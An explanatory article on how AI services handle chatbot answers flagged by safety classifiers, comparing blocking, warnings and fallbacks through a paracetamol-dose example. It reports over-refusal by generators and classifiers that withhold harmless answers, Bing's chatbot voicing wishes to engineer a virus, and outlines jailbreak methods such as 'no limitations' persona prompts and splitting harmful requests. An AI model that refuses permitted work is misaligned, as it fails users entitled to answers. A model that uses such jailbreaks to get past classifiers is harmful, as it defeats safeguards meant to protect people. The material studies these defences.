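# Warning, blocking or replacing an AI answer that a safety classifier flags

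## How a classifier comes to flag an answer the model has written

The company behind a chatbot trains a large language model, called the generator, to write answers and decline dangerous requests. Many companies also run a second system, called the safety classifier, which checks the user's request, the answer or both for harmful content. The classifier produces a score and flags the content when the score passes a threshold that the company or an app's developer has set.

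Sometimes the generator writes an answer that the classifier flags. The service needs to set a rule for these cases in advance, because no human will read the answer before the user does.

Suppose a nursing student asks a chatbot how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) can kill an adult, and why emergency doctors ask what time the patient took it. Any pharmacology course covers this, and a correct answer includes a lethal dose. The same answer would be useful to a worried parent and to a person planning suicide, and no one could tell from the text which of them is reading it. Microsoft, which sells access to language models through its cloud service, publishes the scale its classifiers use to grade text about self-harm. Medical and educational mentions are graded safe, while instructions for a method that leads to death are graded high, the top grade. The student's answer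 is a medical text that includes a lethal dose, so a classifier could grade it safe or high without clearly being wrong.

### One request from start to finish

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the usual order of events. AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing business, Bedrock is its service for running language models, and Guardrails is a set of filters that developers can attach to those models. The filters check the student's question first. If a filter flags it, the student gets a message that the developer wrote beforehand, and AWS discards anything the generator has produced. If the question passes, the filters check the generator's answer. A flagged answer is replaced with the preset message, but if the problem is private data, such as an email address, the filter can mask the data and let the rest through. If the answer passes, the student gets it unchanged.

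Newer systems have more layers of checks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, describes classifiers that monitor two of the three models during generation and can stop an unsafe answer partway. OpenAI also scans the outputs of certain conversations and runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across many conversations. Some services use a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little computing power decides what a more demanding one examines. For agents that operate software tools for the user, Microsoft also offers checks on what the agent proposes to send to a tool and what the tool returns.

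The student may see an answer before the classifier has finished checking it, because chatbots commonly stream their answers, showing the text as the generator produces it. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a system in which a streamed answer continues until the filter detects something, so the student might read half the explanation before it stops. With streaming off, a flagged answer normally doesn't appear at all. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the answer goes out unfiltered, and only the developer's software receives an error message. OpenAI offers developers a moderation model that can score an answer alongside its generation, but the scores for a streamed answer arrive only once the text is complete, when the student may already have read it.

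### Scores, thresholds and errors

OpenAI's moderation model returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, plus a true-or-false flag. The number is the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category. Three of the categories concern self-harm, and the paracetamol answer would probably score highest in the one that covers instructions for self-harm.

Google sorts its scores into four levels, from negligible to high, and lets developers choose the level at which blocking starts. Sample code in Google's *Safety and content filters* tells a Gemini model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The filter gives the answer a harassment score of about 0.72, which counts as medium. Because the developer set the filter to block anything rated low or higher, the program gets an empty response.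 If the developer had chosen to block only high scores, the program would have received the answer unchanged.

A classifier's score can also reflect either the probability that an answer is unsafe or the severity of the harm. Google's *Safety settings* compares two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first might be more likely to count as unsafe, while a reader might find the second more severe. A filter based only on probability can block a likely insult but allow a lethal instruction that the classifier rates as unlikely to be unsafe. The version of Google's interface that this guide covers uses probability alone. Google's cloud version, by default, blocks an answer when either its probability or its severity is high enough.

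No threshold gets every case right. A false positive is harmless content that the classifier flags, and a false negative is harmful content that it lets through. A stricter threshold produces more false positives and fewer false negatives, and Google advises developers to measure both before choosing one. The companies don't always aim for the fewest errors overall. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in July 2026 that it sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely benign, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get past. It calls this a safety margin. For Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, it made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch.

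This also affects what counts as a false positive. When Anthropic reported fewer false positives for the later Fable 5.1, it defined them as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". A harmless request inside the safety margin doesn't count under that definition, because the company meant to block it. The broader definition, any harmless content that gets flagged, fits the user's situation better, since the user loses the answer either way.

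The base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, is small. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports harassment in 0.88% of conversations in the production traffic used for its tests. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its family, would violate OpenAI's harassment policy. The first figure is roughly a hundred times the second, but it counts whole conversations, while OpenAI's counts only turns in which the model's own output broke the policy. At OpenAI's rate, a classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless turns would raise about 100 false alarms in every 100,000 turns, which would contain only eight or nine harassing answers.

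### Refusals and blocks

When a user gets no answer, the cause may be either the generator's training or the classifier. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers, separates three cases. When a classifier intervenes during streaming, the response ends with a stop reason of "refusal". When the input fails a validation or copyright check, the developer's software gets an error code. When the model itself declines, it writes ordinary text, which the software receives like any other answer.

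The classifier's refusal is also easy to overlook, because it arrives as a successful response and a developer who monitors only errors will miss it. The developer then has to remove or reword the turn that triggered the refusal, clear the history, or send the request to another model, because continuing as before brings more refusals. Users mostly can't tell the classifier's refusal from one the generator wrote. Google notes that popular chatbots respond to a block with a canned message saying they can't help with the request, and this reads much like the generator's own refusals.

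OpenAI warns developers that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. If the generator had declined the student's question and explained why overdoses are dangerous, the classifier might have flagged the explanation.

A classifier that flags a question before the generator answers isn't strictly disagreeing with it, because the generator might have declined by itself. Services often treat flagged questions and flagged answers alike. In Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the same refusal can come before any output or midway through it, and Google's developer interface uses one "safety" error code for both a blocked question and a blocked answer. Microsoft returns an error for a flagged question but marks a flagged answer as cut by the content filter. The distinction matters because a count of flagged questions doesn't show how many of them would have led to a harmful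 answer.

### Why the two systems disagree

Sometimes the classifier is wrong. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a post on Microsoft's Learn site, a developer described instructing a French-speaking chatbot to ask each new user whether they preferred the formal or the informal word for "you". Microsoft's filter labelled the instruction sexual, at medium severity. Other mistakes follow patterns in the training data. Comments that mention frequently abused groups, with words such as "Muslim" or "gay", are more often toxic in that data, and Google cautions that a classifier can therefore treat harmless comments with the same words as unsafe.

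In other cases the generator is at fault, because a user has jailbroken it with a prompt built to make a model answer what it was trained to refuse. An example in Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a 2024 version of its documentation, tells the chatbot that it has a new name and that the character of that name has no limitations. If this works on the generator, a classifier that checks the output may still catch the result, because the harmful text is in the output whatever persona produced it. Companies build classifiers for this kind of disagreement between the two. Anthropic acknowledges that users can trick classifiers as well, in which case the answer isn't flagged and the disagreement isn't visible.

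The generator and the classifier can also both work correctly but enforce different policies. One of Anthropic's refusal categories covers requests that could help develop competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict, and the company says that benign machine-learning work can trigger it. A generator may have no safety reason to decline such work. Developers can add their own policies by adjusting the classifier's thresholds. Google suggests, for example, that a video game might allow more "dangerous" dialogue than other apps. The generator can also decline requests that the classifier would allow. In Microsoft's training exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content*, learners ask for an offensive joke about Scotsmen, which the model may decline to tell even though the filter might have let it pass.

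Finally, one system may have context that the other lacks. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) studied classifiers for models that take images as well as text. They sorted the generator's responses to harmful questions into harmful answers, refusals, and cautions about law and ethics. A classifier that works from the question alone blocks all three. Li and Zhan see this as the main cause of over-refusal, the withholding of harmless answers or of answers to harmless requests. They propose a classifier that uses the model's internal states to predict whether the coming answer will be harmful.

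A classifier can also lack context because it receives less of the conversation than the model does. In Microsoft's 2024 system, the harm filters checked only the latest user message, while the generator received the whole exchange. A novelist's tenth message about a poisoning would have reached the filter without the nine before it, which might have shown that the poisoning was fictional. A classifier can also have more context than the model, as with OpenAI's systems that look for patterns across conversations.

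The paracetamol answer could be any of these cases. The classifier may have misclassified a textbook passage as instructions. The person asking may have invented the course to get past the generator's training. The company may have decided to keep information about lethal doses out of its product, whoever asks. Or the classifier may have received the answer without the earlier messages about an exam. The flag can look the same in all four cases, and the service has to act without knowing which one applies.

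### What a service can do with a flagged answer

| Response | What happens to the paracetamol answer |
|---|---|
| Show | The student reads the answer as the generator wrote it, with no notice. |
| Warn-but-show | The student gets the full answer with either a contextual warning, which stays visible beside or under the text, or an interstitial warning, which covers the text until the student clicks through. |
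| Block | The service withholds the answer before it appears, cuts it off partway, or removes it from the screen afterwards. |
| Regeneration | The same generator writes another answer, perhaps one that explains the liver damage and leaves out the dose. |
| Fallback | A different model, usually a less capable one, takes over the question. |
| Log only | The student reads the original answer, and the service records the flag for later. |

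Most of these options exist in current products. When a biology classifier fires on Fable 5, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 5, a capable model that is less able to help a malicious user with biology. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users choose whether to retry the prompt on a less capable model. AWS calls its log-only option detect mode, and AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends it for testing a filter before it can affect customers. For example, the strictest setting blocks violent content even when the filter's confidence is low, and a developer who discovers this in detect mode can loosen the setting before it affects customers.

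Services also combine responses. OpenAI can steer or interrupt the speech of its live voice models, play a spoken safety message, show support resources on screen or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation.

An intervention is silent when a service blocks, alters or reroutes an answer without telling the user. The company that runs the model doesn't always control whether the user is told. Anthropic's interface, for example, identifies the model that answered and marks where one model took over from another, but this information goes to the developer's software, and the developer decides whether to show it to the user.

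## The case for blocking the flagged answer

Some answers could help a person cause harm that nobody can undo. A warning won't stop someone who wants to cause that harm from reading the answer, and the service can't take the answer back once they have read it. So when the classifier flags an answer that the generator has written, the service should take the more cautious course and block it.

### The premises

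Biological weapons are the standard example of a severe and irreversible harm. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because its tests suggested that the model could give a malicious actor capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. The company expected this to frustrate legitimate users but went ahead because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". OpenAI made a similar choice for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a browser and other software. It treated the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry and turned on the safeguards for that level of capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help someone cause such harm.

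A warning gives the reader information and leaves the choice to them. Someone trying to build a weapon already knows that the answer is dangerous, so a warning is unlikely to stop them. This argument is weaker for a person in distress. If the person asking about paracetamol is thinking of suicide, they may be undecided, and a notice with a helpline number might lead them to seek help.

The last step is to follow the more cautious system, even though the generator could have declined and its willingness to answer could count as evidence that the answer is safe. That evidence is very weak when somebody is attacking the generator, which is what attackers target. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, in tests of the company's first classifiers, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added.

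Most users aren't attacking the system, though, and for them the fact that the generator answered is better evidence that the answer is harmless. Under the rule, users also lose every harmless answer that either the generator or the classifier rejects.

### Failing closed

Engineers call a system fail-closed if it blocks whenever something goes wrong. Park, Kim and Shim (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, apply the idea to AI coding agents. Before a developer's prompt reaches the agent, their filter checks it for passwords, personal data, confidential business information and attempts to manipulate the filter. It blocks the prompt if it finds any of these, or if the classifier takes longer than ten seconds, can't be reached or returns a verdict that the software doesn't recognise.

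Park and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a missed secret means "irreversible data exposure", while a false alarm "merely inconveniences the developer". Microsoft's filter does the opposite, letting answers through unchecked when it is down.

On a test set of 927 prompts, the filter missed 13 of the 368 it should have stopped and wrongly blocked 17 of the other 559. A strictly fail-closed filter would probably have blocked many more harmless prompts. About a tenth of the classifier's verdicts weren't in the required format, and such a filter would have blocked all of those prompts, whereas Park and colleagues recovered the verdicts by another method.

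The reasoning is also easier to accept for a coding agent than for a chatbot. The coding agent's filter protects the secrets of the same company whose developer has to wait, and the developer can delete the password and try again. When a chatbot withholds the paracetamol answer, the nursing student loses out and any benefit goes to someone else. She can't get around the block by editing her question, because she needs to know the lethal dose. For the chatbot, it is an assumption that a false alarm is merely an inconvenience, and somebody has to check it.

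### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented blocking system is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Each classifier is based on a constitution, a set of written rules about what the generator may and may not help with. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making chemical weapons. Anthropic uses the constitution to generate artificial examples and trains the classifier on them.

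The first generation had one classifier for the user's request and another that saw only the answer. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer, so that neither the request nor the answer looked dangerous by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt the system to catch these attacks and then reduced the computing power it needed.

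An exchange classifier replaced the two earlier classifiers. It checks the request first, then checks the answer in batches as the generator writes it, using the request as context. Wording that seems innocent in the answer alone can be suspicious given the request. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the two it replaced.

To reduce compute, the researchers turned the system into a cascade. A classifier that needs less compute checks each exchange first and escalates any it flags to the next stage. Because a flag at the first stage doesn't refuse anything, that stage can flag exchanges more readily. In the final version it escalates about 5.5% of traffic, while the whole system refuses 0.05%, so roughly 99 of every 100 escalated exchanges go on to the user as normal.

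**Probing the generator.** In the final version, the cheap first stage is a linear probe. A generator produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it computes a large set of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* stands for the activations, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The generator has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

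When the probe escalates an exchange, the second stage combines the two systems' raw scores, the totals before σ converts them:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with the classifier works because they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, the combination stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than two separate classifiers combined. However, the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often.

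The probe has to score an answer while it is still being written, but each of its training examples has a single label for the whole exchange. A harmful answer may open with a harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat that paragraph as partly suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training so that errors count most where the probe's harm score is highest. The probe can then give the harmless opening a low score without a penalty, but is penalised heavily for a high score on a harmless exchange. This suits streaming, where one flag cuts off the rest of the answer. The researchers also average the scores across neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word can't stop an answer.

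### What the tests found

Anthropic asked red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The computing figures below are relative to the first generation.

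| Version | Vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probes | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that worked on all eight questions. Four of the attacks on the first generation had worked on all eight, after an average of 27 hours' work each.

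The three later versions together had eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, less than half the first generation's rate. The ranking among those three is much less certain. One more successful attack on the final system would have raised its rate to about 0.010 per thousand queries, higher than either of the other two. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the reward scheme as testing went on. Expert attackers working outside the reward scheme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

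When Cunningham and colleagues evaluated the first-generation design themselves, it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The final system refuses 0.05%, about a third less. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it starts from 0.38%, a first-generation figure from an earlier paper. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it, so its main advantage over them is that it uses less compute.

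The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic in the background. Anthropic's announcement calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. If the paper's definition is right, wrongful refusals can't exceed one in 2,000 queries, but the figure doesn't show what fraction of the refusals were wrongful. The figure also applies only to this classifier, which covers weapons. The nursing student's question falls outside its constitution, and a classifier for self-harm could have a very different rate.

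Even so, cost is no longer a practical objection to blocking. The first generation of classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and Anthropic says the new system adds about 1%. A company can now check every exchange about weapons while interrupting very few users.

### Before, during or after display

If an answer is blocked partway through display, the reader has already seen some of it. Checking the complete answer before displaying it prevents this and so best fits the case for blocking, but it also makes everyone wait longer for harmless answers.

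Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a compromise, which is the default for streamed answers on its cloud service. The service collects a chunk of text, checks it and releases it only if it passes. The student would read the paragraphs about how paracetamol damages the liver and then get an error in place of the chunk with the dose. Anthropic's exchange classifier can also stop an answer midway. With any mid-stream block, the early chunks may still be useful to an attacker, because the classifier passed them before it could check the rest of the answer.

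Microsoft also offers an Asynchronous Filter, which sends each token to the user immediately and checks it afterwards. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or 150 to 200 English words. One short sentence is enough to state a lethal dose, so the student could have read it before the answer stopped.

Removing the text from the screen is then up to the developer's software. Microsoft strongly recommends that developers do this or something similar, but an app that ignores the signal leaves the text on the screen. In Microsoft's sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The app receives the opening words one by one, and the copyright flag that arrives later covers nearly 1,000 characters.

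When Microsoft (2023) introduced late filtering, it limited the option to approved customers and acknowledged that some harmful content might get through. In later documentation, Microsoft opens the option to all customers and recommends it for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing, but recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. These recommendations are consistent with the case for blocking because they favor late filtering where a few seconds of harmful text would do little damage.

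A user can read a flagged answer before the system retracts it. In February 2023, the columnist Kevin Roose asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot about its darkest wishes. As he recounts in The New York Times' *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), it wrote that it would want to engineer a deadly virus or persuade an engineer to hand over nuclear access codes. A generic error message then replaced the answer, but Roose had already read it, and he published its contents. The answer included no instructions, so it did no practical harm, but instructions would have reached him in the same way.

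DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, retracted much longer answers. In *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, Li (2025) tested it for the German broadcaster DW. Asked in English about the detention camps in Xinjiang, DeepSeek wrote 677 words that mentioned "mass detention" and "abuse and torture". Two seconds later it replaced the answer with "Let's talk about something else." An 800-word answer about Tibet disappeared just as quickly. On the Tiananmen Square massacre, DeepSeek stopped almost as soon as it started. Li quoted several of the deleted answers and advised readers to save theirs quickly.

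Few people can read 677 words in two seconds, so retraction reduces what a casual reader takes in. It is much less effective against someone who expects it, because they can record the screen or copy the text as it appears. They also learn from the deletion which answers the company considers sensitive. As DeepSeek's case shows, the same mechanism works for any list of forbidden subjects, including subjects unrelated to safety.

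### What the leading services block

In late 2026 the strictest blocks apply to a few technical fields. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using one model's output to train another). Fable 5 falls back to a weaker model for certain requests in these fields.

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups by how much they favour attackers:

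| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
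| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, studying for certifications | Allow it, apart from false positives |

Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before criminals do. Their requests can look the same as a criminal's, and a classifier usually can't verify that they have permission. Anthropic has changed what it blocks since the launch. It designed Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as Fable 5 but to allow some searches for vulnerabilities. In biology, the block still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design after the August update.

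OpenAI combines classifiers with limits on who gets access. For example, some safeguards keep certain sensitive content from users under 18. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company calls Critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this means that the model, with the right tools, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features at first. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate work.

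General-purpose filters affect much more of ordinary conversation. Microsoft's main categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and a developer who uses them can end up blocking an insult or a medical answer with the same mechanism that others use to block answers about weapons.

### Does the argument reach beyond rare and grave harms?

Most flagged answers have nothing to do with weapons. If a classifier flags an offensive joke, the worst outcome is that someone reads it, so the main premise of the case for blocking doesn't apply. A critic can accept everything Anthropic does about biological weapons and still conclude that blocking suits only a handful of subjects.

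Anthropic concedes much of this in practice, since it sorts cybersecurity requests by potential harm and means to allow the benign ones. But it argues that a block meant to prevent grave harms has to cover some harmless requests too, because dangerous work in biology often looks like ordinary research. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and the makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. People who mean harm can present their work as research, so a block that covered only openly malicious requests would be easy to get around.

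Anthropic adds that a wide block can be temporary. It says that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. After the launch, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model.

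This is a good defence of wide blocks around catastrophic harms. It also shows that much of the original block was unnecessary, at least once Anthropic had a better classifier. It doesn't justify blocking answers that would at worst offend or embarrass someone, because a warning lets the reader decide and a bad decision does little harm.

The paracetamol answer is harder to place, because death is as irreversible as any harm on Anthropic's list. The difference is how much the answer adds to what the reader could find elsewhere. This is decisive under Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks. Its example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in real software. The jailbreak would have been rated severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. The same jailbreak gets the lowest rating today because every scanner detects the flaw.

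The lethal dose of a common painkiller is in any pharmacology textbook, so an AI answer that gives it adds almost nothing for a determined reader. The case for blocking that answer has to rest on the claim that a person in crisis who doesn't get it at once may not look for it elsewhere.

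## The case for showing the answer with a warning

Blocking the paracetamol answer might protect a reader in crisis, but it also keeps the answer from the nursing student. Supporters of showing the answer with a warning give her interests more weight. Classifiers often make mistakes, and adults are entitled to read lawful material. With a warning, readers learn about the risk and decide for themselves, and they can see and report a mistaken warning. So the service should show the flagged answer with a warning.

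### Errors and what they cost

Some wrong flags seem to come from a single word. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, gave an unsafe-content warning for a positive text that contained the word "lesbian". Other wrong flags come from the user's line of work. In *This content may violate our usage policies*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a clinician complained of notices on standard psychiatric terms and on summaries of child-protection reports. A warning delays the clinician by a few seconds but still lets them read the summaries, which a block would withhold.

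Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, measured both false positives and false negatives. They ran classifiers on 258 transcripts of counselling sessions and compared the flags with their own labels for harmful or inappropriate therapist responses.

| Classifier | Harmful responses caught | Acceptable responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | 9% | 3% |
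| Google's ShieldGemma | 3% | 0% |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | 34% | 33% |
| A small model trained on counselling data | 51% | 35% |

The last column is calculated from the balanced accuracy that Kim and colleagues report, which is the average of the share of harmful responses caught and the share of acceptable ones not flagged. Llama Guard flagged both kinds at almost the same rate, so its flags barely helped to tell them apart. About 90% of its flags came from a category that treats specialised medical, legal or financial advice as unsafe, and therapists routinely give advice. The three companies built their classifiers for general use, which probably explains some of the misses, but the model trained for this task still missed about half of the harmful responses.

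Wrong flags are a reason to prefer warnings to blocks, because a reader who gets a warning can still see the answer. At Llama Guard's rate of wrong flags, a service that blocks would withhold a third of acceptable answers, while a service that warns would show them with a needless notice. Readers who see many such notices may stop reading them, however. Harmful answers that the classifier misses are shown without a warning under either policy, so they aren't a reason to prefer one.

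### The reader's own judgement

*A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) reports what comedians thought of writing with language models. One objected to outside filtering because "a writer is going to moderate themselves" and won't use bad material anyway. Several had trouble getting the models to write potentially offensive jokes.

OpenAI made a similar argument in February 2025, when it revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In a blog post quoted by BGR, it committed to the freedom to "explore, debate, and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions", while keeping guardrails against real harm. As heise online's *Model Specs* notes, the models are still not allowed to give detailed instructions for building a bomb.

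The argument doesn't extend to that exception because adults can accept risks only for themselves, not for the people a bomb would injure.

A freedom to read also doesn't imply that a company has a duty to write. A chatbot company that withholds an answer is declining to supply one, unlike a library that removes an existing pharmacology textbook. This objection is weaker when the company sells its chatbot as a general source of information, and weaker still when the generator has already written the answer.

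Generators already add warnings to some lawful material without a classifier. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) tested six models with 17 prompts about 400 books. The models almost never refused. Depending on the model, 38–52% of answers about restricted books contained cautionary language such as "mature content", compared with 29–39% of answers about unrestricted books. Some of this language is ordinary description, since a summary of a novel may fairly mention its adult themes. But if about a third of answers about unrestricted books carry a caution, readers can learn little from it about which books are unusual.

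### What the notice says, and who hears back

A warning informs the reader only if it describes the risk. MiniTool's *ChatGPT this content may violate our content policy* records that ChatGPT's old notice said the content might violate OpenAI's policy and invited feedback from users who thought this was an error. Such a notice would tell the nursing student nothing about paracetamol, and she could read it as an accusation. A more informative notice would say that the answer includes a lethal dose, that anyone who has taken too much needs urgent treatment even if they feel well, and where to find help.

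In Playground, OpenAI's page for trying out models, flagged outputs carry a moderation warning. OpenAI acknowledges in *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* that it tunes the moderation system to catch too much rather than too little. It asks users to click a thumbs-down icon beside the warning if the flag is wrong.

A warning lets the user see the flagged answer and judge whether the flag was wrong. Users can also report a block if the service tells them about it, but they have to guess what the answer contained. Reports about warnings should therefore be more useful to the company, though they correct nothing unless the company acts on them. In the OpenAI forum thread *Usage Policy Content Violation*, foreverlaur, a paying customer with flagged psychiatric intake notes, asked what the point of feedback was if nothing had changed after a few months. One complaint doesn't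 show how OpenAI handles feedback in general, but it does show that users can see and report a mistake without ever finding out whether anyone corrected it.

### ChatGPT's orange and red notices

Until February 2025, ChatGPT marked some flagged text with an orange box but left it readable, and showed a red notice when it hid text. In *Content may violate usage*, a forum user reported that ChatGPT answered simple requests, such as one for an email about a survey deadline, then immediately deleted the answers with a message that the request might violate policy. The user began taking quick screenshots. An orange box would have left the email on the screen despite the mistaken flag.

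OpenAI then removed many of the orange boxes. According to Mashable's *OpenAI strips warnings from ChatGPT, but its content policy hasnt changed* (2025), Laurentia Romaniuk, a product manager for model behaviour, announced the change on X and asked for other cases of "gratuitous / unexplainable denials". Joanne Jang, who led model behaviour, asked users whether ChatGPT had ever refused them for no good reason, or for reasons they disagreed with.

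OpenAI removed the warning in the same week that it released the new Model Spec, but a spokesperson told Mashable that the change didn't reflect the new spec or affect the model's responses. The spokesperson said the company had decided to update how it communicated its policies and would keep the warning for certain violations. The staff posts suggest that OpenAI was also looking for restrictions that annoyed people without protecting anyone.

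OpenAI still warns users on its services. According to *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, when the company's tools detect a problem, it typically either warns the user that their content may violate its policies or blocks the model from responding. It may also stop the user from sharing the chat. A May 2026 blog post, *Why ChatGPT Says 'This Chat Was Flagged for Possible Cybersecurity Risk'*, discusses the notice quoted in its title.

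Some current warnings are about the user's conduct more than the answer. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in the same month, lists warnings as an enforcement action, alongside limiting or closing an account, and says they inform users of possible violations and consequences. Users can appeal an account warning through a link in the notification email. People who expect a warning to count against their account have a reason to avoid the subject, so they are not really free to decide for themselves.

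### Showing the answer without a warning

If the orange boxes didn't change the answers, removing them only took away the notice. That suggests a third option, showing the flagged answer as it is.

When the classifier has seen less of the conversation than the generator, its warning may only distract the reader. The generator can put the caution in the answer itself, worded to suit the question. For the nursing student, it can explain why an overdose needs treatment before symptoms appear, which answers her question about timing and is more useful than a box about content policy. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed out that newer models can reason through a request, and this makes the approach more attractive as models improve.

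If a user has jailbroken the generator, or the generator has misread the situation, the caution in its answer is likely to fail too. Showing the answer without a warning therefore works best for subjects where a mistake does little damage and the classifier has often flagged harmless text.

Outsiders can't easily check how well the change worked for ChatGPT, because researchers can't get the web interface's responses through OpenAI's developer interface. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) therefore approximated them by combining the moderation model's flags with responses from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

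### Leaving the choice to the developer

Some interfaces return the classifier's result with the answer and let the developer decide what to do. For example, when OpenAI's moderation model scores an answer alongside its generation, OpenAI tells developers to review the results before showing the answer, and to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". Microsoft's filters have a similar "annotate only" setting, which reports what the filter detected without blocking it.

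Letting developers choose how to handle a flagged answer is useful because they know things about their users that OpenAI and Microsoft don't. An app for nursing schools could show the paracetamol answer without a warning, a general chatbot could add one, and a homework app for children could withhold the dose.

But this gives the choice to the developer, and the reader may have no more say than under a block. It also gives the developer more work. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model that produces the scores, and warns that policies based on them may need recalibrating. A threshold that works this year might put notices on the wrong answers next year. If the moderation step fails, the software gets an error instead of the scores, and the developer has to decide whether to show an unchecked answer.

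### A grade between safe and unsafe

To warn only about doubtful answers, a service needs a classifier that can identify them. OpenAI's GPT-3 filter graded text as safe, sensitive or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the team that develops the Qwen language models, describes a newer classifier with the grades safe, controversial and unsafe. Content is "controversial" if its harm depends on the context, or if it might count as harmful in some applications but not in others.

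The Qwen team had few examples of controversial text, so it used disagreement between classifiers to find more. In early experiments, doubling the share of safe examples in the training data led a classifier to pass some borderline texts it had previously labelled unsafe. The team split its data into two parts and trained a strict and a loose classifier on the first, using different mixes of safe and unsafe examples. Both classifiers then labelled the second part, and the team marked as controversial any text on which the two disagreed. The team then repeated this with the parts swapped.

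The "controversial" label therefore marks text that a modest change in policy would switch between safe and unsafe. The paracetamol answer might well be an example, and a warning suits such text better than a block. Qwen3Guard doesn't attach warnings, though. It counts controversial text as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode, so a developer who wants a warning has to build it.

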